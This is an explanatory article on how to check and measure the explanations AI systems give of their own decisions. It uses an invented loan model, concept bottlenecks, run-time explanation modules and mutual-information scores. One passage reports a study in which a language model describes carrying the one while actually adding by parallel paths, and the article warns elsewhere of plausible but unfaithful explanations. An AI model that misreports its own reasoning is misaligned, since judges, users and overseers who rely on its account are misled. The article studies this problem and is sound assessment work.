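# Checking and measuring the explanations that AI systems give of themselves

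## What a self-explaining system is and what there is to check

A self-explaining system is an AI system designed to explain its own behaviour. Examples include a program that turns down a loan application and prints its reasons next to the refusal, and a car that can tell a passenger, when asked, why it is leaving the motorway. The idea is older than modern machine learning. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (Elton, 2020) describes self-explaining AI as a system with two outputs, a decision and an explanation of that decision, and refers to 1980s research on such expert systems.

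MYCIN's explanations were easy to trust because the rules they listed were the program itself. A neural network has no such list, only millions or billions of numerical weights set by training, and nobody can read a reason directly from them. Any explanation it gives with a decision is therefore another output, which may misdescribe that decision. Anyone who has to approve or rely on such a system needs to find out whether it really explains itself and whether its explanations are good enough for the people who receive them.

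### Explanations from outside and from within

Many tools of explainable AI, the research field that tries to make such models understandable, work from outside the model. An engineer applies a separate method to a finished model after it has made a decision, which produces a post-hoc explanation. The best-known methods of this sort are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP divides the output among the features of the input using Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. Both produce a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. The model itself contributes only its outputs to the explanation.

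Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, define self-explainability as a system's ability to generate and output explanations of its behaviour at run time. They reviewed 105 studies and found that only 24 met this definition, most of them concepts or early prototypes. They excluded everything that relied on LIME or SHAP because, in their view, a ranking of features is not yet an explanation. Even so, quite different mechanisms can count as self-explainability, since they also accept an external component that does the explaining, treating it as part of the extended system, and propose levels of self-explainability.

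One kind of self-explaining system has to make its decision through concepts that people can read. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained such a network to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. One part of it, g, turns the image x into ratings of ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. Another part, f, turns the ratings into a grade of severity. The prediction is f(g(x)), and f receives nothing about the image except the ratings. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct that rating, and f then uses the corrected rating to compute the grade. Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays (the root-mean-square error was 0.42 for the better variants and 0.44 for an ordinary network). On a second task, telling 200 species of birds apart, the best variant got 19.9% wrong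 and the ordinary network 17.5%. The last step may still be unreadable even when the concepts are readable. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) points out that f can be a simple linear function or another opaque network, and Koh and colleagues used a small neural network for the knees.

A run-time module instead sits beside the system and watches it. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) describes a design called MAB-EX, for monitor, analyse, build and explain. Its main example is a car that has to stop in front of roadworks although the driver sees a free road ahead. The module monitors the car's position and the commands of the traffic controller at the roadworks, and flags the stop as an event that needs explaining. It then searches a separate "explanation model" of which events cause which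 reactions, and tells the driver that other cars are coming through from the far side and that a priority vehicle has registered to pass. Designers can add such a module to any computing system. But the explanation comes from the explanation model, not from the controller that stopped the car, so its accuracy depends on how well that model matches the controller. In the simplest version, where designers write out a tree of causes by hand, the module can explain only what they foresaw.

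Large language models can state their reasons in ordinary sentences without a special component. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) calls these statements self-explanations, and the term can also be used for any explanation that a self-explaining system gives of its own output. The same process generates the answer and the reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that this process has no access to information about how the answer was produced, so genuine introspection is unlikely. That argument is based on how the models work, and tests are needed to measure how often the stated reasons are right.

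### A lender with three warning signs

An invented example makes the tests easier to follow. A lender's model checks each application for three warning signs: high debt (A), a missed payment (B) and short employment (C). It uses these to compute a refusal score between 0 and 1, and refuses the loan if the score is 0.5 or above.

| Warning signs present | Refusal score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | Grant |
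| A (high debt) | 0.6 | Refuse |
| B (missed payment) | 0.6 | Refuse |
| C (short employment) | 0.2 | Grant |
| A and B | 0.6 | Refuse |
| A and C | 0.9 | Refuse |
| B and C | 0.9 | Refuse |
| A, B and C | 0.9 | Refuse |

Either high debt (A) or a missed payment (B) is enough for refusal, and having both is no worse than having one. Short employment (C) always raises the score but never moves it across the 0.5 threshold. The applicant in the example has all three signs, scores 0.9, and is refused.

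This model is small enough that the truth about it fits in eight rows, so anyone can check an explanation against it. That check is hard with a real model. Madsen and colleagues say a main reason faithfulness is difficult to measure is that the true account needed for comparison is inaccessible.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and adequacy

Suppose the lender's system tells the applicant that it refused her because she has not been in her job for long. A loan officer would probably find this convincing, but it is wrong, because with long employment she would still have scored 0.6. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. To cover a table of scores as well, faithfulness can be defined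 as how accurately an explanation represents what the model did or would do.

Jacovi and Goldberg's example is a text generator that developers attach to a model and train on explanations written by humans. The generator learns to write what a person would have written, so its explanations are mainly plausible, and nothing in the training guarantees that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this combination dangerous when much depends on the explanation. Suppose a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of why the model predicted it. The judge may be worse off than with any other kind of explanation, because the judge takes this one for the model's reasoning.

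Researchers have found the same gap in a language model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two paths in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its exact last digit. When the researchers asked how it had arrived at 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the study, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), that such tracing captures only a fraction of a model's computation even on short prompts, so the two paths may not be all the model used to reach its answer.

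The addition case also shows that "what the model did or would do" is ambiguous. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Someone who believed the false story about carrying the one would predict correct sums, and as long as the model adds correctly, its outputs would match those predictions. Elton accordingly distinguishes explanations that reproduce a model's inputs and outputs from mechanistic ones, which follow the actual transformations of the data, so an explanation can succeed as the first kind and fail as the second.

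A faithful explanation is also not always useful. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that her debt is high and that high debt is enough for refusal. Both statements are true. She pays off the debt and applies again, but the model refuses her with the same score of 0.9 because the missed payment is still on her record. The explanation was faithful but not adequate. An adequate explanation lets a given recipient, meaning the person, group or system it is meant for, do what they need it for. The applicant needed to know that high debt and a missed payment are each enough for refusal, and that she had both.

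*Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) analyses a similar refusal. Someone asks for an explanation because a decision conflicts with what she believed, and an adequate explanation resolves that conflict. A bank might tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of €100,000 instead of €50,000. That can be true even if a man with her €50,000 would have got it. The partial explanation hides a bias, so Asher and colleagues require an adequate explanation to expose unfair grounds as well as be useful.

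Whether an explanation is adequate depends on the recipient's task, knowledge and time. *Explainability and the Fourth AI Revolution* (2021) gives the example of a computer that advises its owner to save her work and restart because "a system application has malfunctioned". That explanation is enough for her but useless to a developer repairing the operating system, who needs the name of the program and the error it raised. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe the opposite mismatch, an explanation that tracks the model's decision process accurately but is too technical for its users to act on.

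It is less clear whether an explanation can be adequate without being faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues deny that anyone can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg suggests otherwise. In it, a system highlights the words on which its answer supposedly rests, but it picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, so they do better with the highlights than without them, even though no highlight has anything to do with how the model reached its answer. The explanation is therefore adequate for deciding when to accept an answer. It would not help an engineer repair the model, and users would lose the benefit if the accidental pattern disappeared. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors might treat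 a model's stated reasons as arguments to weigh and not as a report of its reasoning, which fits poorly with their general rule. It seems safer to say that some tasks need faithful explanations and others do not, and to find out which kind a given task is.

Official guidance also treats these qualities separately. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) lists four principles for explainable AI, including that explanations be "meaningful" (individual users can understand them) and have "explanation accuracy" (they correctly reflect the system's process). Meeting one of these principles is not evidence of meeting the other.

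### Verifying a claim and measuring a quality

Some claims in an explanation are either true or false. For example, four rows of the lender's table confirm that "The model refuses every applicant with high debt." A single applicant with high debt who received a loan would have refuted it. When a model has a vast number of possible inputs, one counterexample is still enough to refute such a claim, but proving it case by case would mean checking a very large share of the inputs or all of them, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe. Claims about how a system is built are often easier to settle. An engineer can confirm from the X-ray model's design that f receives only the concept ratings.

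Other questions are about how much a factor matters, and even the lender's table gives no single answer to these. Short employment adds 0.1 to the score of an applicant with no other sign and 0.3 to the score of one with high debt. Both numbers are correct, so a measurement means little unless we know which comparison it is based on.

Jacovi and Goldberg think faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will differ from the model on some inputs. Researchers who treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no property will therefore keep finding counterexamples and judging explanations unfaithful, which doesn't help anyone choose between two systems. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking instead how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or within a particular region of inputs. The argument doesn't apply to models as small as the lender's,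 where one sentence states the complete rule for refusal, but it is persuasive for the networks that lead people to ask for explanations.

Most real assessments involve both verification and measurement. For the X-ray model, one verifies that the grade depends on the image only through the ratings, and measures how well the ratings agree with those of radiologists. If the agreement is poor, the verified fact is of little use, because a rating labeled "bone spur" may stand for something else. Elton found the reverse problem in two networks that classify lung nodules. Each gives a diagnosis along with scores for visual attributes such as the nodule's shape and margin, which its developers presented as the explanation. The developers offered no evidence that the diagnosis depended on the scores, and measuring the scores precisely would not have provided any.

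Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot fill such a gap. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation, so people's approval measures plausibility. Faithfulness requires an independent check, whose result neither the explanation nor the process that trained it can determine. For example, a tester can delete the missed payment from the application and run the lender's model again.

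The order of the checks follows mostly from how they depend on one another. The assessor first makes the claim falsifiable by stating which behaviour the system explains, to whom and for what task. The assessor then checks where the explanation came from, since there is little point in measuring the faithfulness of a text that has no connection with the decision. The next step is to compare the explanation with the model's behaviour. The assessor has to choose among measures of faithfulness that sometimes disagree, and readable architectures and language models each need their own tests. If the developer allows access to the model's internals, the assessor can also look for errors of the carry-the-one type, which behaviour alone may not reveal. Tests on the intended recipients show whether they can use the explanation. Finally, somebody has to set the pass mark, because Beyer and colleagues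 found no formal or customary standard for evaluating self-explainability.

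## Stating who the explanation is for and what it must do

Suppose a software vendor tells the lender that its credit model is explainable. That claim is too incomplete to test. An assessor first needs to know who the explanation is for, which part of the model's behaviour it covers, how long the reader has, and what she must be able to do afterwards.

People often don't state who an explanation is for or what it must do. Beyer and colleagues found a stated or implied definition of explainability in only 56 of the 105 studies they reviewed. Industry seems to do no better. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026) reports preliminary findings from Daimler Truck that practitioners handle explainability ad hoc and have little support in deciding what an adequate explanation would be.

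### Definitions with blanks in them

The most careful attempts to complete the sentence come from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system has to do and how well. *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) treats explainability as a requirement on how well a system does its job, like security and usability. *Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021) reviews 229 papers and gives a definition agreed on in a workshop with philosophers and psychologists. *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems* (Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its definition with hospital robots, and *Explainability Engineering Challenges* (Schwammberger, Mirandola and Wenninghoff, 2024) adds a goal to the definition. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue,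 Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares these definitions and combines them into one. In the table, X is the explanandum, the thing that needs explaining.

| Source | An explanation of X is information that ... |
|---|---|
| Köhl and colleagues | makes any representative of a target group understand an aspect of X when they process it in a given context |
| Chazette and colleagues | enables an addressee to understand X in a given context |
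| Bersani and colleagues | makes X interpretable by a target group |
| Schwammberger and colleagues | makes X understandable by a target group, with respect to a goal |
| Leue and colleagues | contributes to a representative of a target group understanding X, in a context and with a goal |

The choice of verb affects what counts as an explanation. If an explanation has to *make* someone understand, a letter that clears up most of an applicant's confusion doesn't count as one. Leue and colleagues chose "contributes to" because explaining usually takes several exchanges.

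A system then counts as explainable under the weak condition that some means can produce such an explanation. In *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, Bohlender and Köhl (2019) allow the means to be another system, a human expert or a printed manual. A lender with a competent help desk could therefore call its model explainable even if the model itself produced no explanations. Self-explainability is stricter. Bersani and colleagues require the means to be part of the system, while Leue and colleagues require the explaining system and the explained system to be the same. When a vendor calls a system "explainable", an assessor should find out which of the two claims the vendor is making.

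Leue and colleagues then strengthen their definition. The final version requires the information to be "provably correct" and its contribution to understanding to be measurable, because they consider explanations based on false information undesirable. "Provably correct" means that one can deduce the explanation from proven models of the system and its surroundings. This may work for a traffic controller that engineers built from a specification, although Leue and colleagues concede that models of the surroundings are never completely correct. A trained neural network has no such specification of its reasons, so it could hardly give an explanation at all under the strengthened definition. An assessor will also often need to say that an explanation is false, which this definition would make a contradiction. The earlier version is more useful here because it leaves truth to a separate check.

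### Filling the blanks

Bohlender and Köhl use the example of a navigation system to show that an explanation must suit its target group. The system takes a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because it has received a radio message about an accident on the stretch in between. Its message log records the accident in a form that an engineer can read but the average driver can't, whereas an accident symbol on the map may be all the driver needs. Some drivers can't read the map either. Bohlender and Köhl therefore judge an explanation by whether it works for a representative member of the group, with typical knowledge and abilities, so that such cases don't disqualify every explanation. This is reasonable, but a vendor could cheat by choosing a representative who understands more than most of the group. If a lender's "representative applicant" is an accountant, its explanatory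 letter will pass even though many real applicants won't understand it. The vendor's claim should therefore describe the representative, and the assessor should compare that description with the people who actually apply.

An explanation also needs a narrower subject than "the model". In their review, Chazette and colleagues found definitions of explainability that concern the system as a whole, its reasoning processes, the relation between its inputs and outputs, its internal parameters, or its intention. A system may be explainable in one of these respects and not in another. For the lender, a good answer to either "why did the model refuse this application?" or "which applications does it refuse?" can leave the other question unanswered.

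Context includes how much time the person has and when the explanation arrives. Bohlender and Köhl note that a complicated matter may be explainable to someone with an hour but not to someone with a minute. Leue and colleagues describe a man, Bob, who tries repeatedly to get coffee from a smart machine and gives up. He later gets a phone notification that the machine was cleaning itself. They treat the failed order and the notification as two separate contexts. A loan refusal and the letter about it are also separated in time. If the lender has updated its model in between, the letter could describe the model used for that decision or the one that will be used for the next application. An applicant who wants to reapply may need the second, so the claim has to specify which model the letter describes.

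The last thing to choose is the goal, and a bad choice here does the most damage. Leue and colleagues give a consumer's satisfaction or trust as possible goals for the coffee machine. But a plausible explanation can produce trust whether or not it is faithful. It is safer to choose a goal that specifies something the recipient must be able to do or predict. Even then, the recipient could succeed at the task without understanding the explanation. Bohlender and Köhl suggest testing whether an engineer can locate and fix a bug after reading an explanation of it, but they note that someone could simply give her the fix.

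Asking recipients what they want helps less than one would hope. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, describe a "why-not mentality" in earlier research, where people who are asked whether they would like an explanation tend to say yes because they don't think of the drawbacks. Finding out what the recipient is trying to do is probably better.

### One refusal, three recipients

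The applicant in the lending example has all three warning signs, and the model refuses her. At least three people may want that refusal explained. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) would classify her as a "subject", someone the decision affects, with little technical knowledge and little knowledge of lending. The engineer who maintains the model is a "developer", and the lender's compliance officer is a "validator". These labels are rough, since an applicant may work in a bank, and Dhar and colleagues say that one person can hold several roles.

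The applicant wants to know what to change. Removing the debt, the missed payment or the short employment alone is not enough. Removing the short employment along with one of the other two still leaves a refusal, at 0.6. The score drops to 0.2 and the model grants the loan only when both the debt and the missed payment are gone. So she needs to know that both have to go, and that a longer time in her job will not help. She may instead want to contest the decision, which Dhar and colleagues list as another goal of people in her position. If she believes that she never missed a payment, she needs to see the record that the model used, and advice about what to change is irrelevant.

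For the engineer, one refusal is a sample of the model's behaviour. She needs the rule that high debt or a missed payment leads to refusal, which reproduces all eight decisions in the table. Whether that rule is enough depends on her task. Suppose the lender wants to grant more loans and asks her what would happen if it raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. The model would then accept applicants with high debt, a missed payment, or both, because all of them score 0.6. It would refuse only those who also have short employment, who score 0.9. Short employment, which currently never changes a decision, would decide the outcome for every applicant with high debt or a missed payment. The engineer couldn't predict this from the rule, so for this task she needs the scores.

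The compliance officer has to file a short list of principal reasons, a format the law may prescribe. High debt and the missed payment clearly belong on the list, but short employment is harder to classify. It raised the applicant's score from 0.6 to 0.9, yet the model would have refused her without it. It belongs on the list if a reason is anything that raised the score, but not if a reason is something the refusal depended on. Facts about the model don't determine which definition to use, so the officer needs a convention before she can call any list correct.

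Here are three true sentences about the same refusal, and what each would do for these recipients.

| Sentence | Applicant | Engineer | Compliance officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The principal reasons were high debt and a missed payment." | Fails: she may think that fixing one is enough | Fails: it suggests that the model refuses only when both are present | Works |
| "High debt or a missed payment is enough for refusal." | Works only if she knows that her record shows both | Works, unless the threshold is about to change | Fails: it leaves out which of them applied |
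| "With lower debt and no missed payment, the model would have granted the loan." | Works | Fails: it covers one row out of eight | Doubtful: it gives a remedy, from which she must infer the reasons |

For a model this small, a longer text containing all three sentences would be a sensible solution. It would no longer be sensible if the model had hundreds of inputs and the applicant had five minutes to read it.

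Recipients also differ in which qualities of an explanation matter to them. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where researchers tried to match evaluation criteria to contexts of use. One participant, Timo Speith, had counted nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications. For engineers who want to improve a model, the researchers chose how well the model performed after the engineers' corrections, and the explanations' faithfulness, stability (similar cases get similar explanations) and usefulness for action. They considered end users' satisfaction less relevant. For auditors, they kept faithfulness and stability, added actual understanding and coverage of as many cases as possible, and left out performance and reliance. For nurses deciding which patient gets the last intensive-care bed,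 the main measures were whether they chose the right patient and whether they followed the system's advice when it was right and not when it was wrong, while understanding the model was optional.

Experts made these choices through discussion, not experiments, and one of them looks wrong. The list for auditors includes self-reported trust, on the ground that an auditor should believe that she trusts the system. But a good explanation can help her find a fault, which ought to lower her trust. The general approach is more convincing. In the seminar's hiring example, rejected applicants get counterfactual explanations (what would have had to be different), while hiring managers and watchdogs get feature attributions, which can reveal whether the model relies on a protected attribute such as sex. This division is similar to the one between the lender's applicant and its compliance officer.

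### Does an explanation need a listener?

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether an explanation itself depends on its audience, or only the way it is communicated. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) starts with Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who held in 1948 that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. For example, the model refuses everyone with high debt and this applicant has high debt, so the model refused her. This deduction is the same whoever asks for it. Of the five later families of theories in the survey, all except causal realism have a pragmatic element, meaning that an explanation depends partly on who is asking and why.

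In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which asks why something happened rather than one of a range of alternatives, its contrast class. In the lender's case, the model refused the applicant rather than granting her the loan because of her debt and her missed payment, and her short employment had nothing to do with it. But it gave her 0.9 rather than 0.6 entirely because of her short employment. Both answers concern the same run of the model on the same application, so someone who asks for "the" explanation of her result hasn't specified which answer would be right.

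Peter Achinstein's *The Nature of Explanation* (1983) starts from the act of explaining, in which a speaker tries to make something understandable to an audience. Tim Miller's 2019 review of social-science research brought this view to AI researchers. He argues that people typically ask why one thing happened instead of another, and that they expect a few selected causes rather than the complete set. The applicant who heard only about her debt got a selected explanation, and it did not help her.

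Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a view much closer to the objector's. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally. They argue that a network already contains an explanation of its behaviour, namely the computations over learned representations that lead from input to output. They call this the ur-explanation. A person's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation at each step, which requires predicting values close to the network's own at every layer as well as in the output. Its faithfulness does not depend on who hears it, and understanding consists in grasping an explanation that is already accurate.

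An advantage of this view is that Ayonrinde and Jaburi can say what is wrong with a soothing falsehood without mentioning the listener. If explaining only meant satisfying the person who asked, such a falsehood would be an excellent explanation. But their account still depends partly on the listener. They say that explanations are the compressions of the data that help someone understand, and that their research programme depends on a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. They are also interested in the networks themselves, and say that applications such as medical diagnosis are secondary for them. A complete layer-by-layer account of the credit model might be perfectly faithful in their sense without telling the applicant what to do about her debt.

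Bohlender and Köhl try to keep both views by separating information from its representation. The information, for example that there is an accident on the motorway, can't be false and is the same for everyone. The message log and the map symbol are two representations of it, and which one works depends on the reader. Schwammberger (2024) divides the work in a similar way, with systems engineers making sure that the explanation is correct and social scientists making sure that its delivery suits the recipient and the context.

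This works for the motorway because both readers need the same fact. It works less well for the loan. The three sentences in the table carry different information, so somebody has to decide which information to include before choosing the wording. Bohlender and Köhl require an explanation to carry at least the information relevant for understanding, but relevance depends on the recipient's question, so the recipient matters before the presentation stage.

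The recipient also affects which claim gets tested. Bohlender and Köhl accept that what a representation means depends on who reads it. "The reasons were high debt and a missed payment" is true as the compliance officer reads it. If the applicant reads it as "you were refused because you had both, so either one alone would have been fine", the claim she takes from it is false. The objector is right that the truth of a definite claim about the model does not depend on the audience, but an assessor still has to find out which claim the audience takes from the explanation.

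### Relative and still measurable

Even if explainability depends on a recipient, a context and a goal, it may still be measurable. Usability is relative in the same way, and testers measure it routinely. The international standard ISO 9241-11 defines usability for specified users who pursue specified goals in a specified context of use. Testers recruit such users, give them the task, and record how many finish it, how long they take and how satisfied they are. Chazette and colleagues point out that non-functional requirements in general are "subjective, interactive, and relative". Engineers find these requirements difficult to handle but still test them.

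Bersani and colleagues show how a requirement can be numerical and still be relative to an explanandum, a context and a group. They write Q for the quality of the explanations that a means M produces, and ε for a threshold that the group chooses. The explanations meet the requirement if Q(M) ≥ ε. In their hospital example, a nurse and a robot compete for the same medical kit, and the system tells the nurse which factors decided the outcome. One way to measure Q is to ask the nurse to rate a sample of these explanations from 1 to 5, with a threshold of, say, 4. A doctor or a system administrator would have a different explanandum and could set a different threshold.

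The comparison with usability shows that a quality can be relative and still be measurable. But a usability result for experienced pharmacists is little evidence about patients, and no one expects a single usability score to hold for all users of all products. It seems right to limit claims about explanations in the same way.

Usability testing can't establish whether an explanation is true. If most users finish the task quickly and like the product, it is usable. But an explanation makes a claim about a model, and satisfied recipients can all be wrong about that claim. The nurse's ratings have this weakness. If the lender's applicants gave an average rating of 4.5 to the false story that short employment caused their refusals, the story would pass. Someone who fails to complete an online purchase usually notices, but an applicant may follow a false explanation for a year before noticing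 anything wrong. Stumpf and colleagues therefore define fidelity, their word for faithfulness, as independent of any human interpretation. Explanations need a measure of fidelity in addition to the measures that resemble usability testing.

There is also less agreement about what to measure for explainability than for usability, which has its own standard. Groen, Deters and colleagues say that software quality standards such as ISO 25010 cover qualities like explainability insufficiently or not at all. Speith, the participant who counted the 250 properties, adds that studies often confuse understanding the explanation, understanding the output and understanding the model, although a person can do well on one and poorly on the others. For example, an applicant can understand every word of an explanatory letter and still wrongly predict what the model will do with her next application.

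### A claim that an assessor can test

According to *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements*, Köhl and colleagues noticed that the details are often unclear when people demand explainability, and proposed a sentence template with slots for the target group and the context. Obaidi and colleagues want a requirement to state who needs the explanation, in which context, in what form, at what level of detail, and how anyone will verify it. They warn that vague requirements lead developers to build inconsistent solutions that are hard to validate, while overly detailed ones may be impossible to meet. Their tool, which uses a language model to help write such requirements, reduced writing time by 23.5% among six requirements engineers. Eighteen developers found no significant difference in quality between these requirements and ones written by hand, so software can apparently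 speed up the wording, though someone still has to decide what the recipient needs.

For the lender's applicants, a completed claim might read:

> When the credit model refuses an application, the lender's system writes the applicant a plain-language letter. The letter lists the smallest set of warning signs whose removal would have led the same version of the model to grant the loan. After reading it alone for up to five minutes, at least 80 in 100 applicants with no training in credit scoring can tell which of four altered versions of their application the model would grant.

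The lender would have to defend its choice of the 80 and the five minutes, but the rest can be tested. An engineer can trace whether the system wrote the letter. A tester can remove the named signs from an application and run the same version of the model again, and a single refusal refutes the second sentence. A letter that names all three signs to the applicant in the example also refutes it, because removing two of them is enough. Testing the last sentence requires an experiment with people. Its four versions for this applicant could be lower debt, no missed payment, longer employment, and lower debt with no missed payment. The model would grant only the last. A letter that mentions only her debt would fail on the first run of the model, before anyone had to recruit a reader.

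## Checking that the system is the source of its explanation

The lender claims that its system writes each refused applicant a letter giving the reasons. Suppose an assessor finds that a separate program writes the letters by looking up the most common reasons for refusal in last year's files. Many of the letters will be right by luck, but if the engineers changed the credit model, the letters would stay the same. An assessor should accept the system as the source of its explanation only if a change in how it decides would also change the explanation.

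### Six levels of self-explainability

In their review, Beyer and colleagues propose six levels of self-explainability, modelled on the well-known levels of autonomy. The table applies them to the lender.

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Gives no explanation | It prints "refused" |
| 1: ready for self-explainability | Holds an explanation that someone can retrieve while it runs | A loan officer can look up the reasons |
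| 2: self-explainability | Detects behaviour that needs explaining and explains it unprompted | It sends a letter after each refusal |
| 3: target-specific | Fits explanations to different recipients | It also writes a report for the compliance officer |
| 4: adaptable | Adjusts an explanation or elaborates on request | It answers the applicant's follow-up questions |
| 5: full | Explains all past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to every relevant recipient | It also tells the engineer what a higher threshold would do |

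No working system in the review got beyond Level 2. Of the 24 studies that met the definition of self-explainability, five reached Level 2 and eight reached Level 1. The other eleven are concepts, and their levels are goals. The scale is also hard to apply consistently. The review rates MAB-EX, the design that monitors a system and builds explanations of its behaviour, at Level 4 in its text but Level 3 in its table.

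These levels mostly measure initiative and flexibility. Beyer and colleagues require an explanation to contain a reason for the behaviour, but no level includes a test of whether the reason is true. A system that sent every refused applicant a false reason could therefore pass for Level 2, while one with an accurate log that somebody has to look up would stay at Level 1.

No accepted evaluation standard fills this gap, and the review found that nobody had tested whether self-explanations are robust, for example whether two nearly identical applications get the same reasons. An assessor can therefore use a vendor's claim to have reached some level to learn which functions the system has, but she still has to trace where the explanations come from.

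### Inspecting a run-time module

MAB-EX is a good design to practise on because its four stages have separate jobs. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) describes how, in the build stage, the module uses observed behaviour to find the system's current state in the explanation model and the events that led there. Presenting the result is a separate stage, so that different recipients can get different versions. For the car that stops at roadworks, an assessor could inspect the following.

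| Stage | What the module does | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Records the car's position and the traffic controller's commands | Whether the record matches an independent recording of the same drive |
| Analyse | Flags the stop as an event that needs explaining | Which puzzling events the module misses when someone replays old drives |
| Build | Finds the stop in the explanation model and traces the events behind it | Whether the explanation model and the real controller react alike to the same events |
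| Explain | Tells the driver about the oncoming cars and the priority vehicle | Whether the message keeps the content of the explanation that the module built |

The build stage deserves most of the assessor's time. An explanation model that engineers derive from a specification describes the controller they meant to build. If a programmer made a mistake, or someone has updated the controller since, the explanations will describe a different controller from the one in use.

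The assessor can test for this by changing the controller in a simulator. She could remove its rule about priority vehicles and replay a drive in which that rule had caused a stop. If the car now drives on and the module still reports that it stopped for a priority vehicle, the report doesn't even match what the car did. In a subtler failure, the car still stops, now because of oncoming traffic, but the module still mentions the priority vehicle, which shows that the explanation comes from the explanation model alone.

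### What different kinds of access allow

Changing the controller requires access that an assessor may not have. Beyer and colleagues distinguish three perspectives from which a system can generate explanations: outside, inside, and a hybrid in which some components are transparent and others opaque. The same three perspectives apply to assessors.

| Access | What the assessor can use | What she can establish |
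|---|---|---|
| Outside | Decisions and the explanations that came with them | Whether explanations contradict decisions |
| Partial | Logs, the explanation module, or the ability to run the model on inputs she chooses | Whether the explanation module receives anything from the model, or whether a stated reason survives a test |
| Full | Code, weights and perhaps training data | Which computations lead to the explanation, and whether it changes when she alters the model |

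A simple test, given full access to a model, is to damage it and check whether its explanations change. Elton describes an experiment by Julius Adebayo and colleagues on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's output. The maps looked nearly the same even after the researchers had randomised many of the network's layers. An explanation that barely changes when so much of the model is randomised can hardly be describing how the model works.

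### Measuring the link between two outputs

Elton proposed a way to measure the connection without damaging anything. His example is the pair of lung-nodule networks. As he describes them, the diagnosis and the scores for visual attributes, such as the nodule's margin, come from separate branches that start from a shared layer.

The proposal relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent:

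MI(X, Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

Call the units of the shared layer L₁ to L_N, the diagnosis D, and one of the attributes A. Elton's relatedness score is then

R(A) = Σᵢ MI(Lᵢ, D) × MI(Lᵢ, A)

A unit adds to the score if its activity is informative about both the diagnosis and the attribute. The probabilities must be estimated from data, which Elton considers the main practical difficulty.

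A more basic problem is that a shared cause can produce a high score. For example, a shared layer might have a single unit that is on for large nodules and off for small ones, with both sizes equally common. Whenever the unit is on, the diagnosis branch outputs "cancer" and the attribute branch outputs "irregular margin". Each output shares one bit of information with the unit, so R = 1 × 1 = 1, the highest score that a single on-off unit allows. Yet both outputs depend on the nodule's size and not on its margin, and an engineer could delete the attribute branch without changing any diagnosis.

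The score can also be zero when the two outputs are closely connected. Suppose two independent on-off units are each on half the time, and both branches output "yes" when exactly one unit is on. The diagnosis and the attribute always agree, but neither unit alone gives any information about either output, so R = 0. And since R is a sum over units, duplicating the size unit in the first network would double its score, which makes it hard to choose a pass mark.

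Elton warns that his measure doesn't quantify the flow of information through the network. He also suggests training a separate model to predict the diagnosis from the attributes alone. If this model is less accurate than the network, the network must be using something besides the attributes. Equal accuracy would prove much less, because models with very different mechanisms can be equally accurate.

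In this case, the network's wiring is more informative than either measurement. If no path leads from the attribute scores to the diagnosis, the scores cannot have influenced it. The X-ray model for arthritis has such a path.

### How little an outside auditor can learn

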